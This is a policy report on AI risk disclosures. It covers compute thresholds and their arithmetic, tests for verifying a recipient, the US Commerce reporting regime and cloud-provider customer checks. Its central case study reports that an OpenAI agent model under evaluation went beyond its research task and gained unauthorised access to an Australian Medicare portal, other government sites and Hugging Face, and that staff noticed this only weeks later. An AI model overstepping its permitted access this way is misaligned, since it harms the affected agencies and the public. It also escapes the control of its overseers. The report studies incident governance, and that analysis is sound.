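# Who should receive AI risk disclosures, and how recipients are verified

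## What is an AI risk disclosure, and what does its recipient do?

An AI risk disclosure is information about an AI system's computing power, capabilities, risks or failures that a company gives to an outside body, the recipient, voluntarily or because a law requires it. Most of these companies develop advanced models or rent out the chips on which others train them. The recipient may be a regulator such as the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models. For some incidents in California, it is the state's Office of Emergency Services. It may also be an AI safety institute, a state-backed body that evaluates advanced models and usually has no power to regulate them.

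Disclosure matters because developers know things about their models that outsiders cannot observe. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues that reporting would alert the people who must deal with the risks, push developers to be more careful and help policymakers write better-informed rules. Governments have acted on this reasoning unevenly. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers of the largest models to report on their training runs and safety tests, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. According to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, providers' duties under the EU's AI Act apply from 2 August 2025, and the Commission can fine them from 2 August 2026.

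Before a company sends a disclosure, it therefore has to find the right recipient. It also has to carry out recipient verification, which means checking that the recipient is genuine, has authority to receive the disclosure and can protect it.

### Three kinds of disclosure

In a compute notice, a company tells the recipient that a training run, or a cluster of chips large enough for one, exceeds a size limit set by law. For example, a provider whose model passes 10^25 arithmetic operations in training must notify the AI Office within two weeks, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary of the rules. The notice contains almost nothing about danger, but it gives the recipient time to ask questions or prepare tests before anyone deploys the model. It is most useful before or during the training run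 and loses most of its value after release.

In a risk or capability assessment, the developer sets out what a model can do, what harm could follow and which safeguards it has built. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for an early-warning system in the United States, gives a hypothetical example. Partway through a training run, a developer finds that its model has become much better at exploiting weaknesses in the software of critical infrastructure. It tells a government coordinator, which passes the report to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. CISA verifies the result, and federal agencies then work with the developer to find and patch the weaknesses using the model. A year later a hostile state builds a model of similar strength, and its attacks achieve very little. Defenders need the report before the capability is public or a rival has it, and nobody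 can say in advance whether that leaves them a year or a few weeks.

An incident report describes something that has gone wrong or nearly has. For example, an intruder might copy a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which anyone with enough hardware can use to run it. The thief can run the model at once, so the recipient needs to hear within hours or a few days. The strictest legal deadlines are on that scale. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), the AI Act allows two days after a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten after a death and fifteen in other cases, while California's SB 53 allows fifteen days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

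Early reports contain less detail, because a company rarely knows the cause of a breach on the day it happens. The European Commission's draft template for incident reports, which Sidhu and colleagues compare with two others, requires little about causes at first and leaves the root cause to a final report. Laws also define "incident" differently, so the same theft of model weights could be reportable in the EU but not in California. California's SB 53 makes such a theft reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury. The Commission reads the duty on providers of the most capable models as covering serious cybersecurity breaches, including the copying of model parameters, even if no one has been harmed.

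The audience also varies. Kolt and colleagues would give details of current and upcoming training runs only to government, because they are commercially sensitive. Safety evaluations, dangerous capabilities, incidents and near misses would also go to other developers and independent experts, who can use them to avoid the same failures. They concede that the two groups of information overlap. For example, a new technique for making a model follow instructions is both a safeguard and a trade secret.

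### Training compute and its arithmetic

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in a computer's version of scientific notation. Training compute is the total number of these steps used to train a model, whereas FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues) compares the total to the distance a car has travelled and the chip's performance to the car's speed. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, or in some rules a cluster's capacity, above which a legal duty applies.

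The European Commission gives providers a simple formula for estimating the total from hardware: C = N × L × H × U. Here N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the average utilisation, meaning the share of that peak which the chips actually achieve. Take a run on 20,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, that lasts 90 days at 35% utilisation. Ninety days are 7,776,000 seconds, so

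C = 20,000 × 7,776,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 ≈ 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

The cluster adds about 6 × 10^23 FLOP each day, so the training run passes the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP after about 16.5 days. A provider that waited the full two weeks to notify the AI Office would do so around day 30, with two months of training left. The run would need about 165 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in Executive Order 14110 and in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, but it stops at day 90.

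The result rests on several assumptions. The chip speed is close to the 989 trillion FLOP per second that the European Commission uses for Nvidia's H100. All the chips run for the whole period, and the total leaves out any other work on the model before or after the run. Utilisation of 35% is a guess, and a low one beside the 50% in the Commission's own examples. It changes the answer a good deal:

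| Average utilisation | Total after 90 days (FLOP) | Days to pass 10^25 | Days to pass 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 5.4 × 10^25 | 16.5 | 165 |
| 50% | 7.8 × 10^25 | 11.6 | 116 |
| 70% | 1.1 × 10^26 | 8.3 | 83 |

With the same chips over the same period, a better-run cluster would put the training run on the other side of the higher threshold. The European Commission accepts any estimation method as long as the provider believes the figure is accurate to within 30%. For the run above, that means a true value between about 3.8 and 7.1 × 10^25, which is precise enough to tell which side of each threshold it falls on. An estimate of 0.9 × 10^25 would leave it unclear whether a run crosses the EU threshold, since the true value could be as high as about 1.2 × 10^25.

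Providers must also decide which operations to count. As a general rule, the European Commission wants them to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data) and the generation of private synthetic data, even samples the developer discards. It excludes safety evaluations, failed experiments that informed the staff but did not otherwise contribute to the model, and the compute used for a larger "parent" model whose outputs a smaller model learns to imitate. Pistillo and colleagues note that there is no agreed standard and that published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from general data. Two companies could therefore honestly report different totals for the same model.

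### Why compute is the trigger, and where it fails

Regulators set thresholds by compute largely because they can measure it. Pistillo and colleagues note that a developer can estimate compute before training, that an outsider can verify it afterwards, that it broadly tracks performance, and that it is expensive enough to keep academics and small firms out of scope. No test of dangerousness has all of these properties, and most tests need a finished model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what regulators can measure.

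The compromise has become harder to defend as developers have found other ways to make models more capable. Pistillo and colleagues cite estimates that improvements after training, such as giving a model tools, can equal a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute. Even a 5-fold increase would lift the example run to the equivalent of 2.7 × 10^26, well past a threshold that its official total doesn't reach. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) also considers the compute that a model uses when it answers. In an illustrative comparison, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might match a different design trained with 10^26 by sampling many answers or reasoning for longer. None of the three regimes that Ansari reviews, in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom, attaches a duty to compute used after training.

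Compute thresholds can also depend on subject matter. Executive Order 14110 set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousand times lower than its general threshold, because a small specialised model might help someone make a weapon. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that such thresholds work only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold stay harmless. The first condition could fail if developers learned to spread one training run across many small sites, which would be harder to detect.

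Critics disagree about how useful compute thresholds are. Ansari reports researcher Sara Hooker's view that the relation between compute and risk is neither stable nor consistent in direction, which would make any fixed threshold arbitrary. Pistillo and colleagues want a threshold that triggers further scrutiny and that regulators keep up to date, and Ansari also keeps it as a first screen. This more modest use seems right, because a harmless model above the threshold only means some paperwork for its developer, while a dangerous model below it leaves the recipient with no notice at all. The recipient therefore has a strong reason to accept capability assessments and incident reports from companies that never cross a threshold.

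### The recipient's jobs

A recipient can have up to six jobs. It accepts disclosures through a point of contact (a named desk, portal or official) and confirms receipt. It authenticates them by checking that each report comes from the company named on it. It analyses what they mean. It warns others, such as the operators of a power grid or a foreign government. It responds, for instance by running its own tests or asking the developer for stronger safeguards. It enforces the duty to report by penalising companies that stay silent or mislead.

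Several bodies can share this work. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* divides it between finders, who discover a capability; a coordinator, which collects and sorts reports; and defenders, who can act on them. The defender may be CISA for a cyberattack, or the developer itself if it loses control of its model. Kolt and colleagues likewise expect that specialist cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies may be better recipients in their own fields than any single office.

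The EU has put more of the jobs in one place. The AI Office receives reports on general-purpose models. According to its guidelines, the European Commission can act through that office to demand information, evaluate a model, request mitigation or a recall, and fine a provider up to EUR 15 million or 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is larger. The law requires the competent authority to take measures after a serious incident with a high-risk AI system (one in a use that the AI Act regulates most closely), but according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the Commission can choose whether to take comparable action on the most capable general-purpose models.

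When the jobs are divided, one of them may be left to nobody. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found eight jurisdictions with no duty to report serious incidents from general-purpose AI. Two of them already had institutions that could handle such reports, an evaluation body in Canada and a financial supervisor in the United Arab Emirates. In all twenty jurisdictions, every existing duty requires a single company or agency to report on what it controls. If the same failure appeared in five companies' models, each company might file its own report, and no body would be responsible for noticing the pattern.

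Receiving a report achieves little if the recipient doesn't do the later jobs. Sidhu and colleagues point out that collecting information about incidents does not by itself reduce risk. More reports can even slow a recipient down, particularly where staff review each one by hand. The criteria for incident channels in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reflect this concern. They include an official channel and a legal duty to use it, but also arrangements for institutions to share information and published records showing that officials received and handled specific incidents. A company can look for the same things before it relies on a channel.

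### Three tests of a recipient

The identity test is whether an email address, web form or telephone number belongs to the organization the company means to reach. An impostor who collected capability reports would learn the most dangerous things that current models can do and which companies have those models.

The authority test is whether a law or official mandate entitles that body to receive this kind of disclosure. A genuine government body can fail this test, so a company that sends a mandatory report to an expert evaluation office the law does not name may not have met its duty. Authority also affects what a company can safely send. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* gives the example of a model that infers classified nuclear information, where a person could face criminal penalties merely for prompting the model to produce it.

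A recipient passes the capacity test if it can protect the information it receives and act on it. Kolt and colleagues list four qualities that a government recipient needs: information security, technical competence, governance capacity (the resources and legal power to respond) and independence. Legal power belongs under authority, and the rest belong under capacity, including independence, because a body with a motive to bury a report will not act on it properly. The list omits identity, perhaps because Kolt and colleagues were thinking of known government agencies, not an address on a web page.

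The strictness of the capacity test should depend on what the company is sending. A leaked compute notice gives competitors a clue about a training schedule, but a leaked capability report could give an attacker a working method before anyone has patched the vulnerable systems.

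## What happened when OpenAI reported an incident to a public inbox?

In September 2026, OpenAI told an Australian government agency that one of its models had broken into the agency's website three months earlier. It sent the disclosure to the agency's public inbox for reporting security flaws, and the Prime Minister's office heard of it nine days later. OpenAI had no legal deadline and no designated recipient. According to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026), OpenAI and its rival Anthropic have acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they currently decide for themselves whether to notify anyone.

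Outsiders can follow the case almost hour by hour because Katy Gallagher, the Minister for Government Services, tabled nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament on 23 November, at a senator's request. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, built a timeline from them. The times below are Australian Eastern Standard Time.

### From the portal to the Prime Minister's office

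During internal training and evaluation, an unreleased OpenAI model was working as an agent (a system that takes actions online by itself) to research public spending on medicines. It went beyond that task and gained unauthorised access to non-public files on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. An agency called Services Australia runs Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme. The access took place between about 4 and 5 am on Friday 19 June. It was still 18 June in California, which probably explains why some accounts, including The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), give the earlier date.

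In July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to store and share code. OpenAI then began searching its earlier training and evaluation runs for other victims. It did not find the Medicare incident until August, and its security team had recorded it internally by 12 August. The same review found activity on the websites of three other Australian bodies: the national health statistics institute, Victoria's health department and the New South Wales crime statistics bureau. These incidents look less serious. The material from the health statistics institute appears to have been public anyway, according to OpenAI's account, which IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces at length.

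On 1 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's Deputy Prime Minister, Richard Marles, in person. Neither man raised the incident, according to *Culmea ironiei*, a summary of Guardian Australia's reporting by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3.

The email reached Services Australia at 2.42 am on Thursday 10 September. Its five paragraphs described the flaw in the portal, reported no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, and offered a briefing with supporting evidence. The agency's cybersecurity team found it at 2.12 pm on Friday, 35 and a half hours later, during what the documents call a "daily sweep" of the inbox. A strict daily check would have found it within 24 hours, so Thursday's check presumably missed it or took place before it arrived.

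The team started to test the claim after the weekend, on Monday 14 September. It confirmed the flaw on Tuesday with the help of penetration testers, who attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses, and rated the impact "low". At 5.26 pm that day it informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, and at 6 pm the agency took the portal offline.

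The news moved up through the government more slowly. Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief information security officer, briefed Gallagher's advisers on Thursday 17 September, in what began as a regular catch-up. On Saturday 19 September her team informed the offices of the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, and several other ministers. The National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute, launched by the government earlier that year, also learned of it that day. That afternoon someone in the minister's office had texted McDonald to ask whether the agency had involved the institute. He replied that it had not, because his team had concentrated on verifying and fixing the flaw. The staff member suggested sending the institute some advice on Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

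### Where the 92 days went

The time between the breach and that Saturday divides into three stages, and a designated recipient would have affected each of them differently.

| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days | Would a designated recipient have shortened it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 19 June to 12 August | 54 | No |
| Decision to disclose | 12 August to 10 September | 29 | Only with a deadline attached |
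| Routing after receipt | 10 to 19 September | 9 | Yes, most of it |

OpenAI knew about the incident by 12 August at the latest, so the split between detection time and decision time is approximate. If its staff found the incident a few days earlier, detection took a few days less and the decision a few days more.

Detection took well over half of the total time, and changes to the government's inboxes could not have shortened it. The model was running without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products, and nobody at the company noticed what it had done until the review. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the activity and alerted staff to check it urgently, but outsiders have only the company's word for this. OpenAI has also blocked live internet access in these research environments and paused training and evaluation that involve tool use for its most capable models.

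Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that the 29-day delay occurred because the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. A deadline would have overridden that motive, but a published address for AI incidents would not have removed it. California's fifteen-day limit, counted from 12 August, would have ended on 27 August, five days before Altman met Marles.

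A named contact might still have helped a little. The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* reports that Kwon told the inquiry OpenAI had been trying to work out a standard for its voluntary actions and should have consulted more people about it. The company had also informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about similar incidents. A company sending that many notices will make fewer mistakes if each government publishes one address and says what information it needs.

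The delay mattered even though OpenAI's model had finished its work in June, because anyone else could have found the flaw while it remained open. It stayed open on a public website for 88 days, including 34 after OpenAI had recorded it. Tony Burke, the Minister for Home Affairs and Cyber Security, has said that the usual gap between detecting a flaw and exploiting it has shrunk from about two and a half years to about ten hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an aggregator's copy of a news report. If he is right, the email went unread for more than three times as long as an attacker typically needs. Kwon agreed at the hearing that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

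A designated recipient would have made the most difference at the routing stage. Services Australia already had a security operations centre staffed around the clock, and its analysts worked on the case overnight on the Monday. If they had received the email on the Thursday morning, they could plausibly have confirmed the flaw and closed the portal by Friday. The AI Safety Institute and the cyber coordinator could have heard on the first day, because they did not need to wait for the agency's tests. The tests would have taken about as long, since only the agency could examine its own server.

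### A genuine address with a narrow purpose

OpenAI's choice of address was defensible in some respects. The inbox was genuine, belonged to the agency with the faulty software, and existed to receive reports of security flaws, so it passed the identity test. The agency also had the authority to take a vulnerability report, and it fixed the problem.

The email also disclosed that an AI developer had lost control of a model on the open internet, but nobody who read the inbox was responsible for dealing with that. The agency treated the email as a report about its own software, and a submission to the minister on 18 September described the incident as low impact and without regulatory implications. The data breach was indeed small, and Albanese later called its direct implications minor. But it was also the first AI incident of its kind in Australia, and the company's models could have done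 the same to any other agency. A recipient responsible for AI incidents would have had a reason to ask about other victims in the first week.

The email also never reached the police. HeadTopics reports that the Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry they had not begun an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Several Australian AI experts have called for OpenAI's prosecution, but whether the company broke any law remains disputed.

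A central recipient would therefore have to work alongside the affected agency's own inbox, because the agency needs the technical details to repair its system and someone else needs to know that a model misbehaved. Kwon similarly told the inquiry that the company should use all the right channels so that several parts of government hear about an incident. The New South Wales and Victorian bodies belong to state governments, so a federal desk would still have had to pass the news on to them, or OpenAI would have had to write to each one.

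The email of 10 September gave no sign that the model had accessed credentials (passwords, keys and similar secrets), and the ministerial submission eight days later repeated that assurance. But OpenAI's public account at the end of the month lists credentials among what the model retrieved from Services Australia. The company may have used the word in two senses, or it may have learned more in between. Either way, a minister received an assurance that OpenAI's later account appears to contradict. This weakens the argument for waiting until the facts are clear, because OpenAI had already waited four weeks and its account still changed. Recipients should therefore treat the first notice as provisional and ask for an update by a fixed date.

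The government and OpenAI also had no rule on who could tell the public about an incident and when, so officials had to negotiate one while still checking their logs. On 18 September an employee in Gallagher's office noticed that OpenAI had just disclosed six other incidents and promised to publish further ones within six business days if they were ready, or twelve if they needed a minor investigation. The employee asked McDonald whether the Medicare breach would be among them. McDonald said he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing about it without mutual consent.

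### Apology and criticism

Albanese revealed the incident in New York in late September, before a speech at the United Nations. OpenAI followed on 28 September with *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), in which it apologised for both the unauthorised access and its response. It also offered to help Australia develop practical ways for developers and governments to identify and disclose such behaviour by AI systems. At the hearing, which Altman had declined to attend, Kwon repeated the apology. He said that "it is better to inform even with partial information", and that the company would now notify those affected immediately and send regular updates.

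The company's later conduct gives some support to that promise. The week before the hearing, it alerted the New South Wales government to another incident within 48 hours. But the alert was voluntary, and ministers, lawmakers and journalists were watching the company at the time.

The government mainly criticised the delay and the choice of address. Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" and said he had told Altman so. He also objected that OpenAI had only sent an email to an address for the general public, according to *OpenAI admite falha em alerta sobre intrusão de IA em plataformas*, a report by the Portuguese public broadcaster RTP. But after the apology he described the company as very constructive and open, according to Mediafax's *Compania OpenAI și-a cerut scuze public*. Jo Briskey, who chairs the parliamentary committee that questioned Kwon, called the incident "utterly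 unacceptable".

Ministers have said much less in public about the government's own nine days. Marles said the official review found that Australia had very good cybersecurity protections. However, in an earlier audit, the national auditor judged that Services Australia, the agency concerned, had only "partly effective" arrangements for managing cyber incidents, according to the Australian Computer Society's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024). The auditor was mainly concerned with recovery after a major attack, so its finding does not explain the slow inbox, but it suggests that the agency was a weak place to start a chain of notifications.

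### What Australia has decided, and what it has only agreed to consider

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led a rapid review of the incident across several agencies. On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. It has withheld the full report, which Albanese suggested was for national security reasons, so the public cannot see how the reviewers judged the route the email took.

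The government committed itself only to examining mandatory reporting, though much of the press coverage made the outcome sound firmer. The recommendation it accepted asks it to *consider* mandatory, time-bound reporting of misaligned behaviour (actions by an AI system that its developers did not intend) and of cyber incidents that AI agents cause. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays The Guardian's report, keeps that wording, but Albanese told reporters that the recommendations included mandatory reporting by AI companies. The government also accepted a recommendation to explore protections for companies that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities.

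The government made a stronger commitment in a separate announcement the same day, saying it would legislate mandatory protections for companies that build the most advanced models and wish to operate in Australia. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an Australian law firm's analysis, lists six planned duties, including notifying the government rapidly of incidents. The others concern security controls, risk management, independent evaluation, published safety frameworks and keeping up with new rules. A new regulator would enforce the duties and could penalise companies that fail to notify quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

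| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Duty to notify the government of incidents | The government has announced it and plans a bill for 2027 |
| AI safety regulator with power to impose penalties | The government has announced it and plans a bill for 2027 |
| Length of the reporting deadline | Under consideration, with no period announced |
| Protection for companies that report | Under consideration |
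| Crime of failing to prevent harm by an AI model | Under consideration |
| Which models and companies the duties cover | Open |
| The point of contact for reports | Open |

Albanese said that national AI standards, due by the end of 2026, would set out how companies must notify the government. On 2 December, Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) still described these standards as proposed. Since the government does not plan to introduce its bill until 2027, any standards that appear before then will presumably not be backed by the new penalties.

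The parliamentary committee on AI has gone further than the government on some of these points. Its final report calls for clear reporting deadlines and for evaluators who work inside AI companies with "employee-like access". Such evaluators might have shortened the 54 days that detection took, which a reporting duty alone could not have done. The committee also supports "limited-use" protection, under which regulators could not use a compulsory report to penalise the company that sent it, but could still penalise the company using evidence from their own independent investigations.

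The argument for this protection is that companies will report sooner if what they report cannot be used to fine them. In the Medicare case, the rule would have kept the email of 10 September out of any penalty proceedings while leaving Services Australia's server logs available. But officials might never have looked at those logs without the email, so lawmakers would have to decide whether evidence that a regulator finds only because of a report counts as independent. They would also have to decide whether prosecutors could use the report if parliament creates the new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm. A company that could face criminal charges based on its own report has a reason to wait, as OpenAI did, until it knows more.

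The planned duty also doesn't specify which agency should receive reports. Companies would have to notify "the Australian Government", which on 10 September could have meant Services Australia, the Signals Directorate, the cyber coordinator or the AI Safety Institute. The government has assigned model testing to the institute and enforcement to the regulator, and either could run the inbox. The Australian Computer Society has asked where the people with the skills to test models and investigate incidents will come from, which matters as much for the inbox as for model testing.

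## Who should be told about large AI training runs and computing clusters?

From January 2024 to January 2025, the United States required developers of the largest AI models to send compute notices and safety-test results to a single recipient, the Department of Commerce. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), best known for controlling exports of sensitive technology such as advanced chips, handled the reports. The requirement ended before BIS had finished writing its permanent rules.

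### The American experiment

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required companies developing a "dual-use foundation model" to report their training plans, who held the model's weights, how they protected both from theft, and how the model did in red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour. The term meant a large general-purpose model that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. Anyone who owned or acquired a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

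The order set compute thresholds of 10^26 operations for models in general and 10^23 for biological ones. It also set a threshold for clusters, which *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives as a capacity of 10^20 operations per second, with links between machines faster than 100 gigabits per second.

That capacity is the combined peak speed of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Running at 35% utilisation, such a cluster would pass 10^26 operations in 33 days, but a much smaller one could do the same work more slowly. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10^26 needs around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation, and the European Commission's formula gives only about 38,000. By either estimate, a company could train a reportable model on a cluster too small to require reporting. Heim and colleagues accept that the threshold would miss some capable clusters,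 but think it would still show the government who the main owners of computing power are.

BIS began by sending a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The White House announced the following Monday that reporting had begun. According to Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data*, industry groups objected that government review would slow innovation, and a Commerce spokesperson declined to say which companies had to comply. The secrecy protected the companies' plans, but it also meant that a rival or an employee could not notice if a company was missing from the list.

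Major developers and computing providers had answered the survey by September 2024, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's note *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) points out that no model had yet reached 10^26 operations. The survey was therefore mostly useful for learning about the companies' next models.

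On 11 September 2024, BIS proposed making the survey a regular reporting requirement. Under the proposal (Federal Register, 2024), companies would report each quarter on what they had done in the past quarter and what they planned for the next six months. A company that had answered the survey would report only changes. A company that no longer met the conditions would still have to confirm in seven quarterly reports that it had nothing to add.

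Reports covering the next six months would catch most large runs, because few companies rent tens of thousands of chips on short notice. But if a company decided on a 90-day run in the first week of January and started at once, the run would be almost over when the quarter ended on 31 March, and BIS would learn of it only after that.

The schedule was even less suited to reporting unexpected capabilities. Chaudhry (2024), in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, a response to BIS from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, argued that a model's abilities can change in important ways within days. He asked BIS to require companies to report any unexpected dangerous capability within a week of discovering it.

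BIS took comments on the proposed rule until 11 October 2024. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal in mid-November. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which removed the basis for the rule.

The revocation ended the instruction for Commerce to collect the reports. It did not change the Defense Production Act, the 1950 law Biden had relied on, or the department's delegated power to survey industry under that law. A later president could therefore order similar reports without a new statute, as long as Congress keeps renewing the Act.

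Trump's Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, asks for much less. It invites developers to give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as infrastructure companies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a classified test of cyber capabilities will determine which models the order covers, and the arrangement will have gaps if major developers decline to take part. The National Security Agency and the Treasury lead the work on access and disclosure, and the order lists no task for BIS. The government would see a finished or nearly finished model but would get no notice of the training run or the cluster.

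### Why an export-control bureau received the reports

BIS was chosen largely because of the law Biden used. He had no AI statute, so he relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets a president demand information from companies to study whether American industry can support the national defence. An earlier order had delegated that power to Commerce, which had passed it to BIS. BIS already had regulations for such surveys, which the proposed rule would have amended.

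BIS therefore had to present AI risk as a question about defence supply. Its Federal Register notice gives four main reasons for collecting the reports: military manufacturers will need access to advanced models, those models must be reliable enough for dangerous work, they must withstand cyberattacks, and the country must prepare for enemies who use similar models to build weapons. Only the last reason is mainly about dangerous capabilities. It can justify testing whether a model helps a novice make a biological weapon, but it would be a weak basis for asking about a model that defrauds consumers or gives harmful medical advice.

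BIS suited the work in other ways. The Act's confidentiality protections would have covered everything that companies submitted. BIS's export controls had also brought it into contact with the companies that make and rent out chips, so it could compare a developer's account of its hardware with what it knew of the market. Heim and colleagues recommended a central authority for AI risk inside Commerce partly because it could use these contacts. The department also houses the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had to write guidelines for testing models under Biden's order.

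BIS was less well placed to judge the tests. Smith, Stanley and colleagues (2024) note in a RAND study, *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk*, that the order required companies to report the tests they had run but not to run any, whereas the EU's AI Act makes certain evaluations compulsory. A developer that tested very little could therefore comply with the order by filing a very short report.

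Even a long report might mislead a reader who could not see how the developer had tested its model. Chaudhry noted that developers commonly report average results, although rare extreme results matter more when the danger is a biological attack. He wanted BIS to collect the raw data, including outliers, along with anonymous profiles of the testers showing their expertise and any financial ties to the developer. An official could then tell whether a test that found no danger was run by a pathogen specialist or by someone who did not know what to look for. But BIS would have needed either its own specialists to use this material or a routine for passing it to NIST.

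Developers also had a reason to be guarded with BIS, because it decides which technologies need an export licence. If a company reported a model's alarming new ability, BIS might use the report to justify restricting that model's sale abroad. Keeping the report confidential would not remove this worry, since BIS would still read it. Chaudhry proposed letting employees write to BIS in confidence, partly in case a company's official report left out what its researchers had found.

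BIS also lacked a good way to check what it received. Heim and colleagues argue that the Defense Production Act lets the government gather information to assess industry but does not establish continuing channels for sharing and verifying it. They wanted new legislation to create those channels.

### Should the developer or the cloud provider report?

A developer knows the most about its own training run. It can tell the recipient the run's purpose, the planned compute, the kind of data, the security around the weights and the results of any tests. But it can also withhold this information, and a recipient that relies on developers alone may never find out. Most false alarms from developers would be harmless, such as a notice for a run that the developer later cancels.

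Companies that rent out computing power are a second source of information, because many developers train on hardware they do not own. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes a scheme based on banking rules, which require banks to establish who their customers are and tell the government about suspicious activity. Cloud providers would do the same for any customer whose use of compute passed a threshold.

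The provider would collect the customer's registration details and the names of its directors. It would also record the date and place of birth, nationality, home address and official identification number of each beneficial owner, meaning anyone who controls the company or owns at least a quarter of it. The customer would explain in general terms what the compute was for. The provider would keep these records itself and report only customers who matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Possible warning signs include being on a US sanctions or export blacklist, strong links to a country of concern, unexplained funding, and a request for far more compute than leading models normally need.

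A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme, drawing on BIS, NIST and FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime bureau. The unit would learn about suspicious customers, but not about an ordinary American company with clear ownership that was training a very dangerous model. The proposal dates from October 2023 or earlier, when a main aim was to stop Chinese military suppliers from renting chips they could not legally buy, and the reporting criteria reflect that aim.

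Compute providers could have little time to verify a large customer's identity. Egan and Heim suggest warnings when a customer reaches 50% and 80% of the threshold, with access cut off at 100% if the identity checks are unfinished. They would start with a threshold near the compute used for GPT-4, which the European Commission puts above 10^25 operations. A customer with 20,000 chips running at 35% utilisation would trigger the first warning on day 8, the second on day 13 and the cut-off on day 16. The provider would have about a week after the first warning to trace the customer's ownership, which might run through a chain of holding companies. In practice it would probably start earlier, since orders of this size usually go through a sales team.

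#### What a provider can and cannot see

Cloud providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can estimate how much compute a customer has used without looking at its data. That total is only an upper limit on the compute used in any single training run. A customer that rented 5,000 of the same chips for a year at 35% utilisation would use about 5.5 × 10^25 operations. It would pass a threshold of 10^25 after 66 days even if it used the chips only to answer questions from the public. Experiments also add to the total. Egan and Heim estimate that a developer's total use can be two to four times the compute of its actual training run.

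Heim and colleagues looked for ways to tell what a rented cluster is doing. They expect a frontier training run to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of traffic among them and little communication with the internet. Researchers have trained software on such signals, and one classifier distinguished ten kinds of AI model with 95% accuracy in a collection of more than 3,000 workloads. But those researchers mostly ran the workloads themselves, on a few types of hardware, and real customers' workloads would be more varied.

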